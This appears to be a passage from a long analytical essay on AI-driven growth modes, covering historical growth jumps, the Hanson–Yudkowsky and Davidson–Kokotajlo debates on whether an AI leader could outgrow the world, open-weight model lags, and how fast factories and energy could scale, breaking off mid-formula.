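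Industry, like farming, has spread through the world before the start of the next growth mode, but the margin depends on when industry became dominant. If that was in 1903, the margin is well over a century. If it was only in 2020, and AI starts another mode in the next few years, industry will have taken almost as long to spread as the next mode took to arrive.

The later date, 2020, reflects the uneven spread of industry, according to Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who defends Hanson's separate modes. Growth took off first in Britain and the Netherlands, then in the rest of Europe and its offshoots, then in Japan, and later elsewhere. Suppose ten regions switch abruptly to a faster mode, one every 20 years. World growth then climbs gradually for about two centuries, and a curve fitted only to the world total shows a single slow change with a late midpoint. On this reading, the 2020 date is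 a rough measure of industry's co-option time.

Uneven spread can't be the whole explanation. Even Britain's growth didn't reach 3% a year until the twentieth century, and it never came close to the 12% that the CES fit gives for a completed industrial mode. Erdil accepts that the change was gradual even within countries. That makes 240 years more of an upper estimate of how long the spread took, because it also includes the time pioneers needed to finish their own transition.

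Industry spread much faster than farming in calendar time. Hanson tentatively suggests that this is because seeds and tools pass between neighbours, while scientific knowledge passes between specialists who may live far apart. But growth sped up even more, so industry took two to four times as long to spread as farming had when measured in doublings of the new mode. A pioneer of industry therefore had more time, relative to its own growth, to get ahead of the others.

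### One long acceleration

All of this assumes that history contains separate growth modes. If growth instead accelerated continuously, there were no jumps, and so no definite length of time between them.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known argument for continuous acceleration in 1993. He argued that more people have more ideas, better ideas allow the land to feed more people, and so a larger population grows faster. As evidence, he found that, among societies long isolated from one another, those with larger starting populations had made faster technical progress. David Roodman's version, described in his essay for Coefficient Giving, uses world product since 10,000 BC and adds random shocks. He estimates that growth speeds up by nearly half each time output doubles, and his best-fitting curve becomes vertical in 2047.

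Growth has not been accelerating like that lately. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition, in which people have fewer children as they grow richer. Extra output then stops producing extra people, which breaks Kremer's loop. AI might restore the loop if it could do people's work, because extra output could then pay for extra AI workers.

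Erdil replies that such a long period of steady growth is what we should expect if growth modes are separate, whereas the view that growth accelerated continuously needs a special explanation for it. He also doubts that population was the driving force, since industry began in Britain and the Netherlands rather than in France, India or China, which had far more people.

Roodman's own tests give Erdil some support. When Roodman fits the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though the model has by then been fitted to the earlier growth. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Hanson's best curve for continuous acceleration has an average error of 10%, far more than his model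 with separate modes, though that model also has more adjustable parameters.

British history fits Erdil's view less well. Britain's economy grew by about 0.6% a year in the three centuries before 1781, doubling about every 115 years. This was already several times as fast as a typical farming economy, so it is unclear whether the new mode had arrived by 1476. Erdil first placed the start of the change in the early seventeenth century, when income per head seems to turn upwards, but that upturn may be an effect of the English Civil War. After a critic showed him the longer series, he agreed that it counted against a sharp break and said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

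Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for continuous acceleration and thinks the early data are too poor to show whether it happened. Using population figures up to 1700, he treated the growth rate as proportional to population raised to some power, and estimated that power. A power of zero would mean steady exponential growth, and a positive power would mean acceleration. His range runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the figures are compatible with either. He also collected archaeological evidence that population growth surged in different regions at different times, often around the start of intensive farming there. This suggests several local jumps, although it is hard to tell whether researchers dated the start of intensive farming to those times because growth picked up then.

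A region that outpaces the rest of the world can also cause a sudden rise in world growth, even if its own growth rate never changed suddenly. While the region is small, it barely affects the total, and by the time it makes up a large part of the world economy, it is already growing much faster than everywhere else.

The dispute has little effect on the comparison of waiting times. On Roodman's curve, as on Davidson's, a hundredfold speed-up takes 99% of the time left. From 8800 BC, that is about 10,700 years, compared with 10,500 in the table. From 1781, it is about 263 years, ending in 2044, while with separate modes the wait has lasted 245 years so far. The two views differ far more about the future. On Roodman's curve, the next hundredfold speed-up would take less than three years, but the world has grown more slowly than that curve since 1990.

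### Using two cases

If the next mode took the same share of the old mode's doubling time to spread as farming and industry did, it would spread in three months to four years. If it took the same number of its own doublings, and doubled output every month, it would spread in four to 16 months. Most of these figures are well below the five years used in the earlier examples. They are hardly forecasts, since they assume that some pattern in how farming or industry spread also holds for AI. But they give some reason to think that a fast mode would spread faster than industry did, though perhaps not fast enough for others to keep up with its pioneer.

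The two cases are also a poor guide to whether the same leader could jump twice. The Near East led the shift to farming but did not start the industrial revolution, and Britain is unlikely to lead the next jump. The waits in the table run from one region's jump to a later jump by any region, so they do not show how long a single leader would take to make both.

The two cases are also not independent trials of how long a new mode takes to arrive. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, expanding trade created a boom in English textiles and raised wages, and expensive labour and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to invent machines. This trade required customers and suppliers abroad, and so a world that had been farming for thousands of years. Hanson similarly suggests that a new mode requires an economy of a certain size. If they are right, industry could hardly have come before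 farming had spread, and the order of past events is weak evidence about an AI leader that can make its next jump with chips it already owns.

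## Whether copying and trade keep the rest of the world close behind

Britain could not keep industry to itself, and the United States overtook it in little more than a century. An AI leader would also have trouble keeping its lead if its methods leaked, customers learned from its products, or it depended on foreign suppliers. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008, and Hanson concluded that "the real sticking point" between them was locality, meaning whether one small group could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

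### Why the richest country has not run away

Yudkowsky asks why, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that has the most doesn't pull further ahead every year. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what richer countries had already worked out.

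In human evolution, by contrast, our ancestors' genetic improvements did not pass to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further and further behind. Yudkowsky argues that if genes moved between species as easily as ideas move between countries, our ancestors would not have got far ahead of other primates. An AI leader's prospects therefore depend partly on whether its improvements spread to its rivals.

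Hanson expects the gains from a new growth mode to spread. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he lists conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap is wider if past wins make the next win easier, if the first to reach a resource can easily seize and defend it, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower if competitors need inputs from each other, if information leaks, and if shared standards help them use that information. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, whereas farming and industry left many survivors. Hanson attributes this difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later transitions.

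Hanson's favourite test case is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse, years before most people had heard of any of them. Yet the team never became radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thinks the team failed because its improvements fed back too weakly and slowly into further improvement.

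### Whether an AI's improvements would leak

Yudkowsky's case for locality starts from how AI programs store what they learn. Two copies of the same program that each see an apple for the first time form separate internal concepts of it, and they need a common language to share what they learned. Programs with different designs have even less in common. The AI projects of 2008 did not buy knowledge from each other, because it was easier to relearn everything from the raw data. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would likewise find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI built differently. Its improvements, and the further improvements they make possible, would then mostly stay inside it.

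He admits that AIs that understood AI research could trade general insights, but he expects an explosion to be under way before there are many such AIs. There is also a motive for secrecy, because no buyer could offer enough for a discovery that would soon let its owner take over the world.

Hanson replies that designs varied so much in 2008 because academics gain little from compatibility, while commercial developers try harder to follow standards and share parts. He distinguishes a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many small pieces of knowledge in it). If AI improves mostly by adding content, many developers can share it, and no single project gets vastly ahead. A local explosion would require a rapid series of powerful insights about architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it a millionfold, and Hanson thinks even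 that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their programmers shared algorithms, and he no longer found a shared explosion completely unthinkable. He still expected a local one because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be large enough to outweigh everything else. He thought a rival only seven days behind could face a huge technological gap.

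Hanson looks more right about compatibility than he did in 2008. The leading language models have broadly similar designs, and developers can train one model on another's answers. Ordinary text serves as the common language that Yudkowsky thought would be hard to create, and the model being trained never needs access to the other model's internal concepts. But this kind of copying only works on models that outsiders can use, so a developer could prevent it by keeping its best model for its own research.

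### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought is the most careful treatment of the question for whole countries. He asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

He argues that once AI and robots can do people's work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. He expects this to accelerate growth, though he notes that most economists do not. On the curve described earlier, larger economies also grow faster. If one country's economy is eight times as large as another's, the smaller economy has grown by only 14% by the time the larger one's curve becomes vertical. At this stage of the argument, the country that starts out largest ends up with nearly everything.

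Countries that trade freely share the benefits of each other's growth, so their combined size matters rather than the size of each country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow on its own, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States' lead in AI could raise its share above half, if that share rose as much as Britain's once did. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

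However, a bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to become dominant. If two blocs follow Davidson's curve and do not trade with each other, a bloc that starts with 70% of world output reaches 90% after growing sixfold. One that starts with 55% must grow 36-fold, and one that starts with 51% must grow almost 200-fold. The other bloc could copy its technology throughout that time.

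The objection about self-sufficiency is that output consists of many different goods, not a single quantity. Growth takes robots, solar panels, chips and the machines that make chips, and no country makes all of them. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) lists a "local singularity" among several visions of the future that assume too much independence from the world economy. In selections he later posted on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people underestimate how much of their wealth depends on trade.

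Davidson accepts that suddenly ending trade would be expensive, but not that it would stop a determined leader. Suppose the United States has over half of world output, and ending trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have over half of world output, and would need 1.6 doublings to regain its previous level. That takes 19 months if output doubles yearly and 11 days if it doubles weekly. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

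This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of its production while everyone else loses one third, its share falls to 43%, and the others together now produce more. A leader that had automated its research but still imported its chipmaking machines might well lose more than the others.

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion the most convincing. Followers can copy technologies that leaders had to discover, as Japan and China did for decades. AI companies reveal a lot even when they publish little. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it showed a graph of performance rising with the computation used per answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When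 a company sells access to a model, others can train on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. This would lower national output but raise the country's share of future world output. Davidson doubts that the United States would choose this, since its companies compete with each other and many Americans would object to making other democracies poorer. He thinks it could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the existing controls on AI chips. A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that help rivals, because it is better coordinated.

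His last objection is that leaving others behind sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of a bloc might foresee this and refuse to start, but they might also take the risk or use AI to make binding promises to each other. Davidson puts more weight on two other replies, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its country from breaking away. So the precedent might deter a loose alliance but would hardly deter a single country.

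He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure how hard that would be, or whether any country would try.

### Where the new factories would be

Davidson expects most of the new manufacturing to happen outside the United States, even if the country had a big lead in AI. Advanced AI would supply a lot of mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are in other countries. In his example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build better robots, and those robots then build the next generation there. The location of the first factories therefore affects where later ones are built, even after human workers are no longer needed.

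A ban on selling AI services abroad would cost American companies a lot of revenue, and Chinese companies might take the customers. If several AI companies compete to supply German manufacturers, the manufacturers may keep most of the gains from using AI. A single seller could charge them far more and perhaps use the profits to buy their factories.

Factories in Germany would not necessarily give Germany control of the new growth mode. Their output would count towards German output, and the German government could tax it. But if an American company owned the factories, or if they could not run without its AI, much of the growth would be absorption by the leader, which national output figures would not show.

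### Copying at human speed and at machine speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates how readily technology would spread. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If a country's technology advances at a hundred times the normal speed, foreign engineers still need about as long as before to work out how a new product functions, so it is obsolete by the time they can make it. Leaks should also become rarer, because AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know anything worth stealing. Even successful spying can be slow to produce results. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

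Davidson answered that faster growth would speed up copying too. Goods would reach foreign buyers sooner, and someone copying a finished product starts with more information than its inventor had. He saw no reason why AI that made invention a hundred times faster would speed up copying any less.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo pictured human engineers competing with superintelligent AI, while Davidson assumed that both sides had similar AI. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might be almost a hundred times faster if Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent AI.

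To calculate the difference this makes, suppose copying a product normally takes two years and the leader now advances at a hundred times the normal speed.

| Speed-up of copying | Time needed to copy | Progress the leader makes meanwhile, in years at the normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 200 |
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 20 |
| 100 times | 1 week | 2 |

The last row is the only one where the follower is no further behind than it would be today. In the middle row, it falls much further behind even though it copies faster than any country ever has.

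Much then depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson pointed out that Europeans could use Chinese AI as well as American AI. Kokotajlo replied that during an intelligence explosion, AI from six months earlier would be far worse. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithms are improving a hundred times as fast as normal, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson largely accepted this. He estimated that a six-month lead at that stage could be worth having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly, so German engineers using Chinese AI might well be too slow to keep up.

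They could instead buy the leader's own AI, if the leader sold it. Davidson thought this likely if two American projects were about equally advanced, or if many companies resold access to one model, because competition would make it hard to refuse customers who wanted to copy American products. A single project that made most of the new products itself would have a strong reason to forbid such copying. Kokotajlo expects that project to keep its best AI for itself, sell the second best, and refuse customers who might become serious rivals.

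Competition inside the leading country also makes it less clear why the country as a whole would pull ahead. An AI company that sells to other American firms can just as profitably sell to foreign ones, some of which have more to offer. Davidson concluded that either the company outgrows the world by itself, or the government has to restrict trade to keep the gains in the country. Kokotajlo assumed that the company and government would cooperate closely, and thought that even a small country such as Israel might then outgrow the world if its lead were long enough.

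### Suppliers that can wait

An AI leader in a hurry would want the skills and machines of existing companies, and some of those companies might be hard to replace. The clearest example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits in return for its help. If the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up.

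Kokotajlo thinks the leader would find a way around this. It could buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff, or pay ASML's suppliers enough to help it build its own machines within six months. Davidson doubts most of this. ASML already keeps important data on computers with no internet connection to guard against hackers, and much of its knowledge is in its employees' heads. Its factories also contain many years of its suppliers' output, so starting again from the suppliers would take many months even with brilliant AI.

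ASML has bargaining power because a second customer will soon exist. Suppliers can use the approaching competition to bargain for a share of the new growth, so a short lead is worth less than it appears. But if the leader could sabotage every rival for years, ASML would gain nothing by waiting. Davidson called this possibility Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

Kokotajlo and Davidson agree on most of the reasoning but disagree on the factual question of whether others will have AI nearly as good as the leader's before the leader has built or acquired most of the world's useful physical capital. Kokotajlo expects the software explosion to lead directly to an industrial explosion, so that the leader is too far ahead to catch by the time others get comparable AI. Davidson thinks the software explosion could fizzle out with years of industrial growth still to come, which would give others time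 to catch up.

A country with 25% of the world's physical capital could match everyone else combined within a six-month lead if its capital doubled every three or four months and theirs stayed constant. Davidson finds it hard to say whether robots and factories could multiply that fast so soon after a software explosion. A company would need far more growth to match the rest of the world. In the scenario Davidson found most plausible, it has a six-month lead and starts with about $250 billion of capital, against $400 trillion elsewhere. Even if its capital doubled in the first month, each later doubling would have to take about 13% less time than the one before. Davidson would still bet against a company growing that fast.

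### How far behind the followers are now

Open-weight models give some idea of how quickly AI itself spreads. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model. A developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, but it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Lags measured at release therefore make open-weight models look closer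 than they usually are.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI averages over all of 2026 so far, using its own capabilities index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and compares those with public questions to those with secret questions.

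| What is compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

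The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most here because an engineer trying to copy a new machine has to handle unfamiliar work. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how a model handles such work, since developers can prepare their models, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen.

The lag of major open-weight models shows no clear sign of disappearing. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 and Amazon Ergo were 95 and 175 days behind in 2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended the trend on one index and projected that the gap would close on that date, though the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four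 months in 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate.

Followers also get older capabilities very cheaply. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in one test of web page design, at less than a tenth of the price per word. Meanwhile, Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, so open models are always catching up.

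Followers can join a growth mode with any AI good enough for that mode, even if it is not the very best. If today's best models could start one, anyone with enough chips would have the software in roughly three to ten months. The shortest plausible gap between a leader's jumps, as estimated in the earlier section, is about three months. Copying at the present pace would be too slow if the gap were that short, but fast enough if it were a year or more. The remaining delay would come from chips, factories and everything else that cannot be downloaded.

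This assumes the lag stays the same length when progress speeds up. All the measurements come from a period when followers had nearly the same tools as leaders and could use the leaders' models.

### Secrecy and export controls

Comparing published models understates the leader's advantage. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that appears to be four months behind is actually seven months behind. During those three months, the company can use the model to build the next one, and competitors cannot train on its outputs.

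Kokotajlo has argued that secrecy can give an AI project an advantage. A project that keeps its own discoveries secret and still uses public ones can have more to work with than anyone else, even if the others together discover far more. Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff appeared earlier, objected that a project has no income if it sells nothing. If selling AI makes other companies rich very quickly, they can soon afford far more chips than the secretive project.

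Kokotajlo replied that investors or a parent company might pay for several years of losses. He later granted that this would be harder in a fast-growing economy, where one year's backers might be relatively poor by the next. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole industry to fund one secret project. A company could also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, though customers might still learn from the outputs.

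Export controls are another way to slow followers down. American controls on AI chips limit how many copies of a model a follower can run and how many experiments it can do, though followers can still copy algorithms and download models. By the figures quoted earlier, the United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022. Yet the open-weight model Raschka ranks best is Chinese, and it is about three months ahead of the best American one. So far, the controls have not kept Chinese developers from following closely. They might matter more in an intelligence explosion, when a country's research workforce would consist largely of the AI its chips could run.

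China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. The rest of the world now gets near-frontier AI mainly through such releases, so it would keep that access, at least for models already published. Access to future models is less certain, because developers could keep them private or the government could tighten the rules. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would then have to build their own or buy access from the leader.

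## How fast factories, energy and law let new growth spread

A country that downloads an AI model able to run a factory still has to build the factory, equip it and connect it to a power supply. The leader faces the same delays when it tries to turn better software into more goods. Slow construction therefore lengthens the co-option time. It also lengthens the gap between jumps, unless the next jump needs only better software.

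### From a downloaded model to a working factory

A follower needs computing power to run the AI. Where chips are available, a data centre can expand quickly. In Epoch AI's record of the largest AI sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 doubled in five and a half months, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. Such a large site is hardly typical, and its chips came from existing plants. If demand for chips far exceeded what those plants can supply, buyers would have to wait years for new plants.

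Robot factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, use car plants as a guide because assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a humanoid robot. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money and demand, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so companies there might do better to convert old ones. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

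Staffing these factories would add little delay. Making ten million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times as many as in 2025, would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the plants, and between 40,000 and 120,000 would run them. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so workers could train during construction.

Parts are a bigger problem. A humanoid has 20 to 40 precision gears called reducers, which slow a motor down so that it can lift a heavy limb. The world makes only enough of the scarcest types for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold in about three years if demand surged.

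Getting permission can take weeks or years, depending on the law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a small example from the COVID-19 pandemic. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Better AI would not shorten a legal notice period.

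| Step | Typical time | Can it overlap with other steps? | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a very large data centre, with chips available | 5½ months | Yes | Somewhat, through faster construction |
| New robot factory in China | 6 to 12 months | Yes, at many sites at once | Yes, perhaps to 3 to 6 months |
| New robot factory in the West | 2 years or more | Yes, at many sites at once | Yes, but not the legal delays |
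| Converting an American car plant | 6 to 10 months | Yes | Yes |
| Training factory staff | Under a year | Yes, during construction | Yes, by guiding workers as they work |
| Making 10 to 30 times as many reducers | About 3 years | Yes | Yes, once robots can help |
| Doubling a country's energy output | About 4 years | Yes, though the other steps need the energy | Yes, by running equipment day and night |
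| Getting permission | Weeks to years | Partly | Only the preparation |

The shorter factory times come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which suggests that robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months. The energy figure comes from the model of the whole economy described below.

A follower with money, chips and permission could open its first robot factory within about a year, since most of the steps can overlap. Converting a whole economy takes longer because the factories have to supply each other with machines, metal and power.

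### The industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories, so physical production grows rapidly. This can't happen today because extra machines are little use without extra workers. As Binder points out, Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, it would be profitable to invest far more of the output in new machines. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of people who earn $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

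Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double about once a year, using input-output tables in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. Steelworks, for example, need ore, coal, electricity and machinery, which is itself made with steel. From these tables and data on each industry's equipment, Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. The rate is 0.56 a year if equipment runs for its present hours, or a doubling every 15 months. It rises to 0.79 if equipment runs nearly continuously, or a doubling every ten or eleven months.

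The calculation assumes that machines replace all workers but that production methods stay the same. This is cautious in one respect, because factories without people could do without much of their present equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems as examples. Binder's headline figure is more sensitive to other assumptions than it appears. If robots and the computing power to replace workers both cost ten times as much as he expects, doubling takes just over two years at present operating hours. An economy without fossil fuels would also take nearly two years to double at today's costs. It might have to give up oil anyway, because building an economy four times larger would use up most of the reserves.

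Some readers of the calculation thought chipmaking would be the real bottleneck because it is complex and its machines take a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not studied the industry in detail and acknowledged that his broad categories might hide a shortage.

An economy reaches these growth rates only after it has shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. The simplest model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* shows how long this might take. Suppose a country puts a share s of its yearly output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. If it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the new sector produces as much as the rest of the economy after

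t = ln(1 + g × c / s) / g

years. Half of all production is then in the new growth mode. If the country puts in 13% of its output, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, this takes about five years. If it puts in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The initial investment matters surprisingly little because the new sector soon grows mostly by reinvesting its own output.

This is the closest the literature comes to a direct estimate of co-option time, at least within a country that already has the AI. Hanson also expected five years, the figure used in the earlier examples.

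A more detailed model covers 71 industries and tracks energy output, because everything needs energy and its supply is slow to expand. In the model, energy output takes years to double, while output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States now makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires.

| Conditions | Energy output doubles after | Energy output quadruples after |
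|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours, no construction delay | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Continuous operation, no construction delay | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Continuous operation, half-year delay, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Continuous operation, one-year delay, 30% of output invested | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

In the first two rows, people's consumption stays at today's level and everything else goes into growth. Investing more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment, which are worth about $50 trillion, doesn't help much either, because most of them are in use and many are houses, which can't be used to make steel.

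The leader needs this time too. A country with 25% of world output has to triple its production to match everyone else, even if their output doesn't grow. Under the conditions in the third row, that takes about five and a half years. With present production methods, no country could outgrow the rest of the world during a lead of six months or a year. But a second jump in software might follow the first after three months, and by then neither the leader nor its followers would have built much.

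Denain and Rivière's forecasts for robots are slower still, partly because they leave out robots that build robots. They assume that human managers and workers run the expansion, and base its speed on past surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite enormous government spending. They forecast that if demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

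Even ten million robots a year would add little to the world's workforce, since billions of people do physical work. If each robot worked around the clock and did as much in an hour as a person, a year's production would replace about 44 million workers, roughly a quarter of the American labour force. In Binder's model, the United States has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, so most of the replacement comes late.

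Much faster growth would need better technology. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, machines reproduce themselves without people, and in the third, factories build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits imposed by natural resources. If output doubled every week, a leader with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world, but it would first have to get through the slower phases, and others could use that time to copy it.

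### Weak links

The estimates so far assume that machines can do all the work in physical production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect the last human tasks to hold growth back for decades. They call these tasks weak links because output depends on all of them, and a vast amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which ones to invert.

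Jones and Tonetti find that automation has mattered greatly because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Without further automation after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. In simulations based on this history, if AI continues the general pattern, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, which hardly counts as a new growth mode. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

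These dates depend on how fast automation has spread in the past. Jones and Tonetti measured that by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". A larger problem is that the simulation leaves out a sudden arrival of AI that can do nearly everything people can. A local jump seems most likely in that case, so their forecast is better evidence about whether such a jump will happen soon than about how fast it would spread.

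Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how much weak links would limit growth if AI automated most tasks. The limit has the same form as the one human tasks set in Tadepalli's model of AI research, but applies to the whole economy. The table assumes that machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated work, and σ again measures how easily one task can make up for another.

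| Share of tasks left to people | Ease of substitution (σ) | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100-fold |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8-fold |
| 5% | 0 | 20-fold |

The last row, where no task can make up for any other, matches one of Binder's arguments. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. Binder also measures only physical production. A shortage of babysitters or singers would slow GDP growth, and Jones and Tonetti would count that slowdown, but the shortage would not stop robots from building more robots.

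How long these tasks take to automate matters as much as the final rise in output. A hundredfold rise spread evenly over 40 years would mean growth of 12% a year, well short of the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. They think automation could plausibly take about 30 to 40 years at most, and that growth would be concentrated at the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. In that case, a follower would gain little from partial automation for decades before its growth took off.

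There might also be too few customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that production has to end in something people want to consume, and that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. Binder expects the owners to keep investing anyway, because a country or company that stopped would fall behind its competitors. This seems right for governments in an arms race, which can use almost any quantity of weapons, but less obviously so for a carmaker.

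### Waiting for experiments

Slow research could not prevent Binder's growth rates, because they require no new discoveries. Faster growth requires new technology, and even a very clever AI may have to wait for physical tests. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a limit on how much intelligence can help.

In Luuk's model, a researcher chooses one idea at a time to test. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

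β + (1 − β) × r

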